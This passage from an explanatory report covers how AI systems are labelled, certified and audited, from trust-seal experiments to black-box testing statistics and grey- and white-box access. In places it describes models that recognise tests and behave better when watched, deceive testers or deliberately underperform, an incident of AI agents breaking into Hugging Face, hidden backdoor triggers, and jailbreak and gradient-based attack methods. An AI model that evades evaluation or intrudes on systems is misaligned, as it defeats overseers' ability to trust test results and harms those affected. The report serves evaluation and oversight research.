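The next year, a preregistered experiment by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), *In seal we trust?*, had less encouraging results. Trust seals generally had no effect on participants' trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants also least understood the seals that certified a formal verification, although they wanted verification most.

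De Almeida and colleagues found that labels had a positive effect in three newer experiments. For the first, they recruited volunteers through social media and direct messages and kept 128 after an attention check. About two-thirds lived in Germany, and the average age was just under 28. Some saw an AI system with a label and others saw it without one. The label raised both cognitive trust, a judgement of competence and reliability, and affective trust, which is closer to an emotional bond. It also raised people's stated intention to use the system. Labels that spelled out the principles behind them had a stronger effect than plain ones.

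The first study's sample was sized to detect a medium effect, so it could easily have missed a small one. The volunteers were also young and mostly German, so their responses provide little evidence about the general population. The results may differ from those of Wischnewski and colleagues because of the wording of the labels, the participants or the issuer. Trust in the issuer seems the most likely explanation, since the results depended on it in Wischnewski and colleagues' experiment, but nobody seems to have tested this across both designs.

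If the issuer matters so much, the choice of evaluator affects whether people believe its findings. In KPMG's survey, people had most confidence in universities, research institutions and healthcare organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest. In the United States, at least half lacked confidence in their government to do so. A government certificate might therefore reassure fewer Americans than a university's would, although the survey measured confidence in institutions' own use of AI, not in their judgement of other people's. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, participants most often favoured an unbiased third party as the issuer.

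Labels can also change how much people say they trust an AI system more than they change whether people act on its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) had participants discuss a real personal dilemma with a chatbot built to flatter them. One warning disclosed the flattery and another described its effects. Both lowered trust slightly. The largest drop was 0.18 standard deviations, in moral trust. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 57% of the warned group would fall below the unwarned group's average, compared with 50% if the warnings had no effect. The warnings had little influence on how far people followed the chatbot's advice, which is what matters if the advice is bad.

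These findings don't transfer easily to frontier models. The label in these experiments usually covers one system with one purpose, whereas a general-purpose model may write poetry well and give dangerous medical advice. The experiments describe unfamiliar products, but people already have opinions about ChatGPT. Real evaluations also reach mixed conclusions that a simple label can't convey, such as METR's corrected time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4. Above all, an experiment that varies only whether a label is present can show that the label raises trust, but not that the trust is well placed.

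### Why publication is not enough

Brundage and colleagues argue that a developer would not earn well-placed trust by skipping the evaluator and publishing everything it knows, partly because some of that information is dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon would also help that person, and a full description of the safeguards would show attackers where they are weak. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect companies to publish less about some risks as misuse grows.

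They also think public information will reveal less as systems change. Tests of public products miss internal models, and a company may also offer versions with fewer restrictions to only a few customers. Systems in which several models work together are harder to understand from their final output. More capable models may also deceive their testers or deliberately perform badly.

Even if the public had complete information, it would need experts to interpret it. In the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, the outside investigators had far more access than the public would ever get, but there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reported that one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' work as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A member of the public with the same files could not realistically reach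 a sound conclusion.

Confidentiality also protects companies that have something to hide. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) point out in *Don't Trust the Process* that competition may tempt developers to overstate how well their systems perform, and that limits on outside access make this easier. Companies commonly justify those limits by citing trade secrets, privacy and security, and an outsider cannot tell whether a refusal is justified or evasive.

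*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes audits as an intermediate solution between secrecy and full disclosure, because an auditor can examine sensitive material that the company will not publish and then report a conclusion. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* goes further and calls for "evidence the public can inspect" that a system meets agreed standards. The two ideas conflict when the decisive evidence is dangerous to publish. One partial answer is to publish the standard, the method and the limits of the auditor's access while keeping the sensitive findings private.

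With outside evaluation, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the developer. This is an improvement only if people can judge auditors more easily than they can judge AI companies. They may be able to, since an auditor's funding, past errors and terms of access are easier to describe than a neural network, but somebody has to collect and publish that information. Justified trust in evaluators is one of the central questions of Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, a programme that is drawing up a roadmap for the field. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States.

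### Trust that a developer has not earned

A weak evaluation may be worse than none. Suppose that half of all developers are careful and half are careless. If a strict evaluation passes 90% of the careful ones and 10% of the careless ones, a developer that passes has a 90% chance of being careful. If a weak evaluation passes 95% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones, a developer that passes has only about a 54% chance of being careful, barely above the 50% chance before the evaluation. If both results are reported as "independently evaluated", a reader who assumes that every evaluation is strict will be far too confident in the developers that passed the weak one.

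*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) cites Enron, Wirecard and Boeing to show that profit and conflicts of interest undermine internal checks. But Enron and Wirecard also had outside auditors, Arthur Andersen and EY, who approved their accounts for years and so gave investors a reason to trust false figures. Those two scandals support strict, independent auditing, and they are evidence that an outsider's approval is not enough.

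Competition among evaluators could weaken standards. In 2024, US senator John Hickenlooper warned that without clear standards companies might "just hire the cheapest third-party auditors to check off requirements", according to Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how*. In the same article, Nicola Morini Bianzino, EY's global chief technology officer, doubted that an AI audit could serve as a certifying mark and said he did not know how it would work technically.

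De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. If the label is strict, this effect is useful because it pushes other companies to earn one. If the label is easy to get, it gives its holder undeserved trust and also reduces trust in careful competitors who did not apply. Small developers that could not afford the process might suffer most.

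Trust gained through certification may not last. According to the company OwnYourAI's summary of an experiment, people lose more trust in an unreliable AI system when it has a certificate, because the certificate raised their expectations. This account is second-hand, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, one bad failure could discredit honest evaluators along with careless ones.

Recent arrangements at OpenAI show how hard it is for outsiders to judge an evaluation by its label. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four research organisations would assess its models and safeguards. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that the terms differed among the four and that OpenAI kept a say in much of what they could examine. The assessors may still do valuable work, but most people will hear only that independent assessors looked at OpenAI,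 and won't know from that whether the examination was close or restricted.

Evaluators can reduce this danger by stating how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditor to audits that can rule out serious deception. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and to treat it as expired when those conditions change, since an update to a model can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. The public barely notices labels and may not notice when one has expired, but journalists and professional buyers could.

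### Investors, insurers and business customers

Professional users of evaluations can read longer reports and sometimes demand better ones. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to give full reports to a company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators, while other readers get a summary or a redacted version. The public would then see the least detail, although it is least able to check what is left out.

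Business customers need to know whether a model will work in their own products and who will be to blame if it does not. A hospital that buys a tool built on a frontier model can hardly test the model thoroughly itself. A shared audit would spare each buyer from repeating the work. It could also help a customer show a court that it took reasonable care, which is useful when the legal standard is unsettled. But a customer who mainly wants legal cover may be content with a lenient audit.

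Small firms have little power to demand audits. Soder and Oueslati contrast them with car manufacturers, which can usually require extensive certification from their suppliers. A small European company that builds on a large developer's model has to accept the developer's terms or go without. They therefore want the law to require assessment of the underlying model. They argue that this would help European innovation by moving the cost from many small companies to a few that already spend millions or billions on training.

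Insurers have a more direct interest in accuracy, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues say that some insurers exclude AI-related harms because the risks are new, poorly understood and potentially catastrophic. Audits could supply the standardised data that insurers need to price cover for developers and for the businesses that use their models. A pass or fail result is nearly useless for pricing, because an insurer needs to know how often something goes wrong and how much it costs, and few evaluations of frontier models measure this.

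Investors use audits in due diligence, the checks they make before putting money into a company. Brundage and colleagues also argue that audits prevent careless developers from undercutting careful ones. Economists call this problem a market for lemons. If buyers cannot tell good products from bad, they will not pay extra for quality, and sellers who spend money on it lose out. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) tested this with a simulated market for AI systems. Hidden quality problems reduced adoption, and even partial disclosure could improve people's decisions. But investors may also profit from rapid growth, and those who already own shares have little reason to want a damaging audit published.

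### What has driven the frameworks

Advocates of auditing have used public distrust as an argument for years. In 2024, Axios attributed the growing interest in AI audits partly to consumers not trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. In a US survey of 2,036 interviews by Fathom (2025), an advocacy body, only 43% of people were confident that government and technology companies could work together to regulate AI effectively.

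But low trust does not explain the timing well. Gallup found less trust in businesses' use of AI in 2023 and 2024 than in 2026. Trust rose gradually until 2025, but no strong system of outside evaluation emerged in that time. In Europe, mandatory outside assessment was probably the most contentious measure in the drafting of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Soder and Oueslati described mounting opposition from industry, and their arguments about trust had to compete with companies' objections.

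The larger concessions came after incidents. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its chief executive, Sam Altman, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included outside auditors. This sequence fits a pattern that Brundage and colleagues see in other industries, where rigorous oversight often began only after a major disaster. It does not prove that the intrusion caused either step, since rivals and politicians were also pressing the industry.

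Public distrust probably matters more as a background condition. It gives politicians a reason to act when something goes wrong and weakens a company's reassurances. By the time OpenAI announced its four assessors in November, Mother Jones was describing months of security failures and falling approval of the company's technology. A developer in that position has a strong incentive to publicly invite outside assessors, whether or not it lets them see enough to reach a damaging conclusion.

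## How black-box audits work and where they fall short

A company that invites assessors can limit what they examine, but it has less control over people who use its product and record what happens. Anyone with an account can send inputs to a chatbot, collect the answers and publish the results. Economists used essentially the same method to study landlords long before anyone used it to study computers.

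### From matched applicants to online systems

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sent out testers to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a later version, researchers send employers pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, such as Emily or Lakisha, and choose at random which employer sees which name. If one name gets more replies across many employers, the name is the likely cause, because nothing else differs systematically. Tests with live actors are harder to interpret, since two people always differ in more than one respect.

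These studies work only if the people being tested don't know it. Employers never consent, and they spend time on applicants who do not exist. Researchers accept this because the evidence is important and hard to get in any other way, but it is harder to justify when the question is trivial. In 2001 a professor at Columbia's business school sent restaurants invented letters about food poisoning as part of a study of customer service, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

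Online systems can discriminate too, and sometimes their owners intend it. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, listed the airline's own flights ahead of better ones. The company's president told Congress that this preference was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 US regulators made the owners of such systems disclose the criteria they used to order flights.

Disclosing an algorithm's code is one way to audit it, but Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this would work for modern platforms. Discrimination is rarely written into a line of code and may appear only when the code runs on particular data. After Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers still disagreed publicly about what it did. An auditor can often learn more by giving a system data and observing the results. Latanya Sweeney did this with Google's advertisements in 2013. She found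 that they were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding names, according to course slides by Penn HCI, a group at the University of Pennsylvania.

Sandvig and colleagues described four ways to audit a platform besides reading its code. Researchers can collect the experiences of ordinary users, send repeated automated queries ("scraping"), run programs that pose as users ("sock puppets"), or pay people to act as testers. Sandvig and colleagues preferred paid testers, mainly for legal reasons. They also noted that the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, without singling any of them out. An audit of Google's search engine examines a single company, which is likely to fight back.

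### The steps of an audit

Suppose that an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot that screens job applicants treats two groups alike. The auditor first has to turn this into a claim that evidence could contradict. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the computer scientists Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur write such a claim as a function g of the system f, and the system complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For equal selection rates,

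g(f) = |rate for group 1 − rate for group 2| − η

where η is the largest gap the standard allows. If η is 5 percentage points and the system selects 40% of one group and 32% of the other, then g(f) is 3 points and the system does not comply.

Next, the auditor builds the inputs, which here could be 400 CVs, each in two copies that differ only in the name. The auditor submits every copy in a fresh session, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones, and records the date and model version. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a careful auditor repeats the queries.

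Scoring is easy if the chatbot replies "interview" or "reject". If it writes a paragraph about each candidate, a person or another model has to decide whether the paragraph is favourable, and the grader's mistakes affect the result.

The auditor then has to decide what the scores support. Suppose the chatbot treats both copies alike in 340 of the 400 pairs. In the other 60, it favours the first group's name 42 times and the second group's 18 times. If the names made no difference, those 60 cases would split like coin tosses, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about three times in a thousand. The auditor can reasonably conclude that the names matter. To judge whether the gap exceeds η, the auditor also has to estimate its size, which here is 24 cases in 400, or 6 percentage points, with some uncertainty either way.

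If the 60 cases had divided 33 to 27, chance could easily explain the difference. That result would not have proved the system fair, because a small test often misses a real gap. Cen and Alur point out that New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, does not address this problem. The city's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" without specifying which hypothesis the auditor should try to reject. If the auditor presumes that the tool complies, the auditor bears the burden of proof, and the employer gains by releasing as little data as possible. Under the opposite presumption, the employer has to supply convincing evidence.

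An auditor who tests many claims at once also needs a stricter threshold. With a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of 20 independent claims, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Finally, the auditor publishes the results. Readers need the claim, the inputs, the dates and the counts to check the work. But Casper and colleagues warn that a developer could use the same information to correct the answers to those particular prompts without fixing the underlying flaw. Some auditors therefore keep part of their test set private, which makes their results harder to repeat.

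### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known public audit of commercial AI products, followed these steps to test a narrow claim. It examined services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled a photographed face "male" or "female". Anyone could buy access to them, and none of the companies had published accuracy figures on the standard tests.

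In two existing sets of test photographs, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries where women held a large share of the seats. A dermatologist provided the definitive labels for skin type on a six-point scale. In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through the three services.

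| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the first row might have thought any of these products was good enough. The portraits included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the 34.7% figure has a margin of error of about six points, far too small to explain the gap. Image quality was a more serious objection, because the European portraits tended to be sharper. So Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. On those portraits, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

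*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the services in August 2018 with the same portraits. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The new versions' error rates were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women and 5.72 to 8.3 points lower overall. The follow-up also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.37% and 22.50%, respectively.

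A commentary in Communications of the ACM cautions that the follow-up does not prove that the audit caused the changes. Companies update their products anyway, and Amazon and Kairos may have differed from the other three from the start. All the companies could also have known which portraits the researchers would use, so the new versions may have improved more on those faces than on others. Still, Microsoft described in a blog post how it had changed its training data and testing so that its software would work comparably across skin tones and genders. The simplest reading is that public embarrassment led the three companies to make changes. The audit had not required their consent. In Bovens's terms, the press and the companies' customers acted as the forum, and the consequences were informal.

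General-purpose models make this kind of audit harder. The services in *Gender Shades* did one task and gave one of two answers, which could be marked right or wrong. A chatbot gives open-ended answers to any question, and people may disagree about which answers are failures.

### What the method does well

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, because only the trained model shows how the product will behave. Models built from the same training data can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on later choices and even chance. The training method and network design do not determine the outcome either. An auditor who examined all of these without querying the model might find warning signs but could not say what the model does. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component.

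The method also avoids exposing trade secrets or private training data. Because the test does not depend on how the system works, auditors can use it on competing products and on redesigned versions of the same product. They can also test situations that have not yet occurred, and they can do so cheaply and often. An equivalent audit of a firm's human recruiters would require gathering everyone involved to judge a stack of applications, and they could pretend to be fair while the auditors watched.

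Companies have argued for black-box testing in their own interest. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Even if Google is right about source code, that does not justify limiting auditors to black-box access. Cen and Alur treat such access as a minimum, and say auditors should also have whatever else they need to test the claim being audited.

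### How many prompts it takes

The most basic limit of the method is arithmetic. If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that one random prompt does not produce a failure is 1 − p. The chance that n independent prompts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in a million prompts, 10,000 random prompts have about a 1% chance of triggering it at least once. The number of prompts n needed for a 95% chance satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the failure rate. When p is small, n is about 3/p, so a one-in-a-million failure requires about 3 million prompts.

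| Failure rate | Chance of seeing one in 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost certain | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | about 3 million |

By the same calculation, an auditor who sees no failures in 10,000 random prompts can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300. At the 1.2 billion prompts a week assumed earlier for ChatGPT, that limit would still allow about 360,000 failures a week.

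Three million queries may be affordable, but the auditor also has to grade the answers. Suppose an automated grader wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand. It would raise about 3,000 false alarms alongside roughly three real failures, and people would have to read every flagged answer. If the grader also misses half the real failures, the auditor needs twice as many prompts.

The formula also requires the test prompts to be a random sample of real use. Outside auditors seldom have one, because the developer holds the usage logs. Auditors who write their own prompts can measure the failure rate on those prompts, but they cannot estimate the rate in public use without knowing how often people ask similar things.

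Targeted search does better than random sampling when failures cluster somewhere the auditor can guess. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 concerns a certain combination of medicines, and the model fails only on those prompts, 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is again one in a million. An auditor who suspects this combination needs only about 300 prompts on it for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, while one who suspects something else may send millions and find nothing. Targeted search is therefore good for proving that a failure exists but poor for measuring how common it is.

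Auditors can also choose each prompt based on earlier answers. Cen and Alur note that this lets an audit detect more violations without raising more false alarms. Automated search and skilled human testers have both worked well against language models, and Casper and colleagues consider some of these black-box methods competitive with methods that use the model's internals. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models and then tried on the closed ones.

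A search needs clues to guide it, and a hidden trigger may provide none. If a model misbehaves only when it meets three particular words in order, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible triggers. Three million random attempts would cover about one in 40 million of them, and the model might respond to a near miss as it would to any other harmless prompt.

For this reason Casper and colleagues say that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Cen and Alur would agree, since every test they describe includes assumptions about how the system generates its answers. They differ mostly about which claims matter. Sampling works well for a claim such as "this tool selects men and women at similar rates", and the assumptions it requires are mild. For a claim such as "this model will never help anyone build a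 weapon", a black-box audit can only find a counterexample or fail to find one.

### What the chosen prompts leave out

Auditors can test only a tiny fraction of the prompts people could type, and Casper and colleagues warn that the choice of prompts biases the results. A model may refuse a blunt request for dangerous instructions but answer the same request from a user who claims to be a nurse. An audit that used only the blunt wording would make the model look safer than it is. Poor prompts can also make a model look less capable than it is, which is just as misleading if the audit concerns dangerous skills. As a precaution, auditors can ask each question in several wordings and report how much the results vary.

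Even a broad set of prompts may not predict behaviour outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that each step from a single model to a complete system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation. A test of a chatbot's answers may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves when it runs for hours with access to files and software.

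Black-box access also prevents auditors from examining the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, the model may have refused it, or a filter may have blocked the request or the model's answer. These refusals look alike to the auditor, but the difference matters if the developer gives some customers a version without the filter, or if someone finds a way past it.

Auditors also can't tell from the outputs why the system behaved as it did. Casper and colleagues report that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match the reasoning that produced them. Auditors who infer reasons by changing the input and watching the output can also mistake correlation for cause. In the CV audit, the matched pairs would show that names affect decisions but not why, so the developer would have little guidance on how to fix the problem. It could retrain the model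 on the failed examples, but that may not remove the cause.

How much black-box access limits an audit depends on the claim being tested. Local Law 144 concerns unequal outcomes, so Cen and Alur doubt that auditors need more than query access and suitable data to check compliance. Many other legal questions depend on intent. According to Cen and Alur, an audit of outputs cannot establish whether a developer knew about a problem, ignored a warning or followed good practice.

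### Models that change and models no one can query

Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in a later work also called *Auditing Algorithms*, point out that the content algorithms select is hard to study because it keeps changing. Language models are hard to study for the same reason. A developer can replace the model behind a product, or alter its instructions and filters, without changing the product's name. Within seven months, the companies in *Gender Shades* had replaced every version it tested. The researchers wanted this result, but it made the published error rates out of date.

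Auditors can watch for such changes by sending the same prompts at regular intervals. If a model passed 95% of 1,000 fixed prompts one week and 91% the next, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But this method misses changes that don't affect the model's answers to those prompts, even if they make it worse at something else.

Uninvited auditors cannot query an unreleased model. Contracted testers sometimes can, but they may get very little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five business days for its Astra model. According to NPR, SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluation, independent evaluators often need at least 20. A short test limits both the number of prompts and the time to follow up on odd answers, where targeted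 search is most useful.

### Models that recognise a test

The landlords and employers in the early studies behaved normally because they did not know that anyone was testing them. Auditors of AI have mostly been able to assume that the systems they test behave normally too. But a developer that knows an auditor's account could treat it differently, and a model that can tell a test from real use could behave differently during the test. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they describe the results of black-box audits as guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice, though they also list resistance to manipulation as an open concern.

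NPR reports that evaluators worry about models becoming more aware of tests and changing their behaviour to pass them. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Artificial scenarios, familiar test questions and unusually tidy instructions could help a model recognise a test.

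Suppose a model fails on one prompt in 1,000 in ordinary use, but recognises nine out of ten test prompts as tests and never fails on those. Its failure rate in the audit is then one in 10,000. An auditor who sends 3,000 prompts has about a 26% chance of seeing a failure, compared with 95% if the model behaved as it does in ordinary use. If the model recognises every test, sending more prompts does not help.

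Uninvited auditors' tests can be harder to recognise because their queries arrive through ordinary accounts among everyone else's. A contracted tester who runs a well-known benchmark through a special account is easier to spot. A model can still identify a test from the content of the prompt, though auditors can make their prompts more realistic by basing them on real conversations that users agree to share. Casper and colleagues argue that searching a model's internal representations can expose deception and other failures that are hard to trigger through inputs.

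It is unclear how much this has distorted results so far. Mallen told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks for any long-term goal beyond the task. Even without such a goal, a model could behave better in a test. Conrad Stosz, who heads governance at the research organisation Transluce, still counts evaluation results among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models.

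### Permission to test

Public audits also carry a legal risk. Platforms' terms of service often forbid automated queries and false accounts, which scraping and sock-puppet audits usually rely on. In 2014 a member of Sandvig's team received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorised access to computers. The team thought it absurd that using a program to imitate a person might break the law when hiring someone to do the same work would not. Some scholarly associations also held that researchers must not violate terms of service, so even a sound audit might be unpublishable.

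In 2021, the US Supreme Court narrowed the Act by holding in *Van Buren v. United States* that people do not violate it merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. The criminal risk to a researcher who only breaks a website's terms is therefore probably lower than it was in 2014. The company can still close the researcher's account, which ends the audit, or sue for breach of contract. Safety researchers are especially exposed because they deliberately try to obtain outputs that developers forbid, and a developer's monitoring may not distinguish them from people who mean harm.

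Software security has partly solved this problem. Software companies offer channels for reporting flaws, legal protections for people who look for them and, in some cases, rewards called bug bounties. At the October 2024 workshop described on Freedom to Tinker, many speakers agreed that general-purpose AI lacked an equivalent and supported scholars' calls for a "safe harbour" for outside evaluators. Its legal part would protect good-faith research from lawsuits, and its technical part would protect researchers from measures such as account suspension.

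Speakers also described how researchers report the flaws they find. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who used to test software for weaknesses professionally, said that field had rules about whom to tell and when. In AI, he said, he had to improvise, and it was unclear whom to notify when a flaw in one model affected every product built on it. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme for coordinated disclosure, modelled on the one for software, that includes a process for settling disputes about whether something is a flaw.

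People who want dangerous outputs could abuse safe harbour by claiming to be researchers. A workable version would probably need conditions, such as prompt reporting to the developer and limits on what researchers may publish. But if the developer decides who qualifies, uninvited auditors would again need its permission.

Since then, companies have made more commitments to evaluators they choose to work with than to others. The White House accord of September 2026 may bring in more contracted testers, but it does not protect researchers who test a public product without the company's permission.

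## What evaluators learn from deeper access

Testers who work with a developer's permission can ask for more than a query interface. Some kinds of access help them find faults faster or learn what a model could do with more effort, while other kinds teach them more about the company than the model.

### Model access, information and time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts. Model access is what the evaluator can do with the model. Model information is what the developer discloses about the model's training data, deployment settings, internal tests and safeguards. The third part is the time the evaluator gets. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so the paper proposes three levels of access that could serve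 as a definition.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, including to versions without safety training, and the model's written reasoning | Adds output probabilities, sampling settings, safety-filter responses and fine-tuning | Adds activations, gradients and fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective |
| Model information | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Adds the methods of internal tests | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
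| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

These levels describe what an evaluator can access, while the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. An audit can therefore rank differently on the two scales. Researchers also draw the boundaries between black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access or a version of it in which evaluators cannot copy the weights. A report that mentions only "grey-box access" doesn't make clear which tests the evaluator could run.

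The main argument for deeper access is that it reduces false negatives, in which an evaluation misses a dangerous capability. For example, if a safety filter blocks an answer, the evaluator may conclude that the model does not know it. An evaluator who does not know that the training data included a specialised area of biology may never test the model on it. If test software fails during a one-week evaluation, there may be no time to fix it and rerun the test. More access can also reduce false positives, because evaluators can repeat a surprising result and check whether something other than a dangerous capability caused it.

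Charnock and colleagues argue that one part of access cannot fully replace another. Even with a complete description of the training data, an evaluator would find it very hard to detect a backdoor through queries, and internal reports are of little use to an evaluator with no time to read them. But one part can sometimes partly compensate for another. Output probabilities, for example, help when an evaluation is short because they give precise results from fewer queries.

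Their paper reviews existing work and does not measure how many false negatives each level of access prevents. Tlaie and Casper, who co-wrote it, had already argued for deeper access. The case for each increase in access therefore depends on what particular techniques can do and how well they have performed in experiments.

### Output probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Grey-box access can let an auditor read these probabilities.

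Suppose the hiring chatbot from the earlier example gives "interview" a 52% probability for a CV with one name and 47% for the same CV with the other. An auditor who could see only the chatbot's answers would need roughly 1,600 answers for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap. An auditor who could see the probabilities would need one query per copy. Either auditor would still need to test many different CVs, since the gap might be reversed for another CV.

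This evidence supports claims about how likely a model is to give a certain answer to a certain prompt, but it doesn't help the auditor choose the prompt. It is also less useful for long answers, because a model can express the same dangerous advice in many ways, each with a tiny probability. If the model reasons at length before it decides, the probability of the final word depends on that reasoning, so the auditor has to go back to sampling many answers.

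### Gradients

A gradient measures how much a small change in one number would change another. Developers use gradients in training to adjust a model's weights, and an auditor can use them to adjust a prompt.

An auditor with access to gradients starts with a prompt and a target, such as the opening words of an answer that the model should refuse to give. The auditor uses the gradient to estimate which changes to the prompt would make the target more likely. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a black-box auditor might have to try all of them to find the best replacement for one token, while one gradient calculation ranks them approximately. The auditor makes a promising change and repeats the process until the model fails or time runs out.

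Casper and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are more efficient than black-box ones and more reliable for finding unusual failures, and that a model that withstands them offers stronger assurance of robustness. Withstanding them still does not prove that a model is safe, because a backdoor that responds only to an exact phrase may give the search no useful direction until most of the phrase is in place.

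Some of the prompts the search finds are strings of odd characters that no ordinary user would type. They show that a failure is possible but give little evidence of how often it happens. The problem is worse for latent-space attacks, in which the auditor changes the model's activations instead of the prompt. These attacks can expose behaviour that no known prompt triggers, but the auditor may be unable to tell whether any user could trigger it.

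### Activations and probes

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. An auditor can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise a pattern in them. To build a probe for deception, the auditor collects activations from known honest and deceptive answers and fits a formula that separates them:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

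Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and the auditor chooses the other numbers so that deceptive examples score high and honest ones low. The probe then scores every new answer.

A high probe score is evidence that the model's internal state resembles its state in the deceptive examples. It is weaker evidence that the model is deceiving anyone, because the probe may have learned some other difference between the two sets of examples. If all the deceptive examples were longer than the others, the probe might partly measure length.

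Other tools do not need labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of "features", each of which tends to activate on a recognisable subject or style. A language model then writes a label for each feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method for turning an activation into ordinary prose. One language model writes a description of the activation, and another reconstructs the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description has probably kept much of the information.

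A close reconstruction does not confirm that every statement in the description is true. A post titled *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that it reflects something in the model's computation. An auditor who quotes such a description has no known correct answer to check it against.

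### Fine-tuning and full weights

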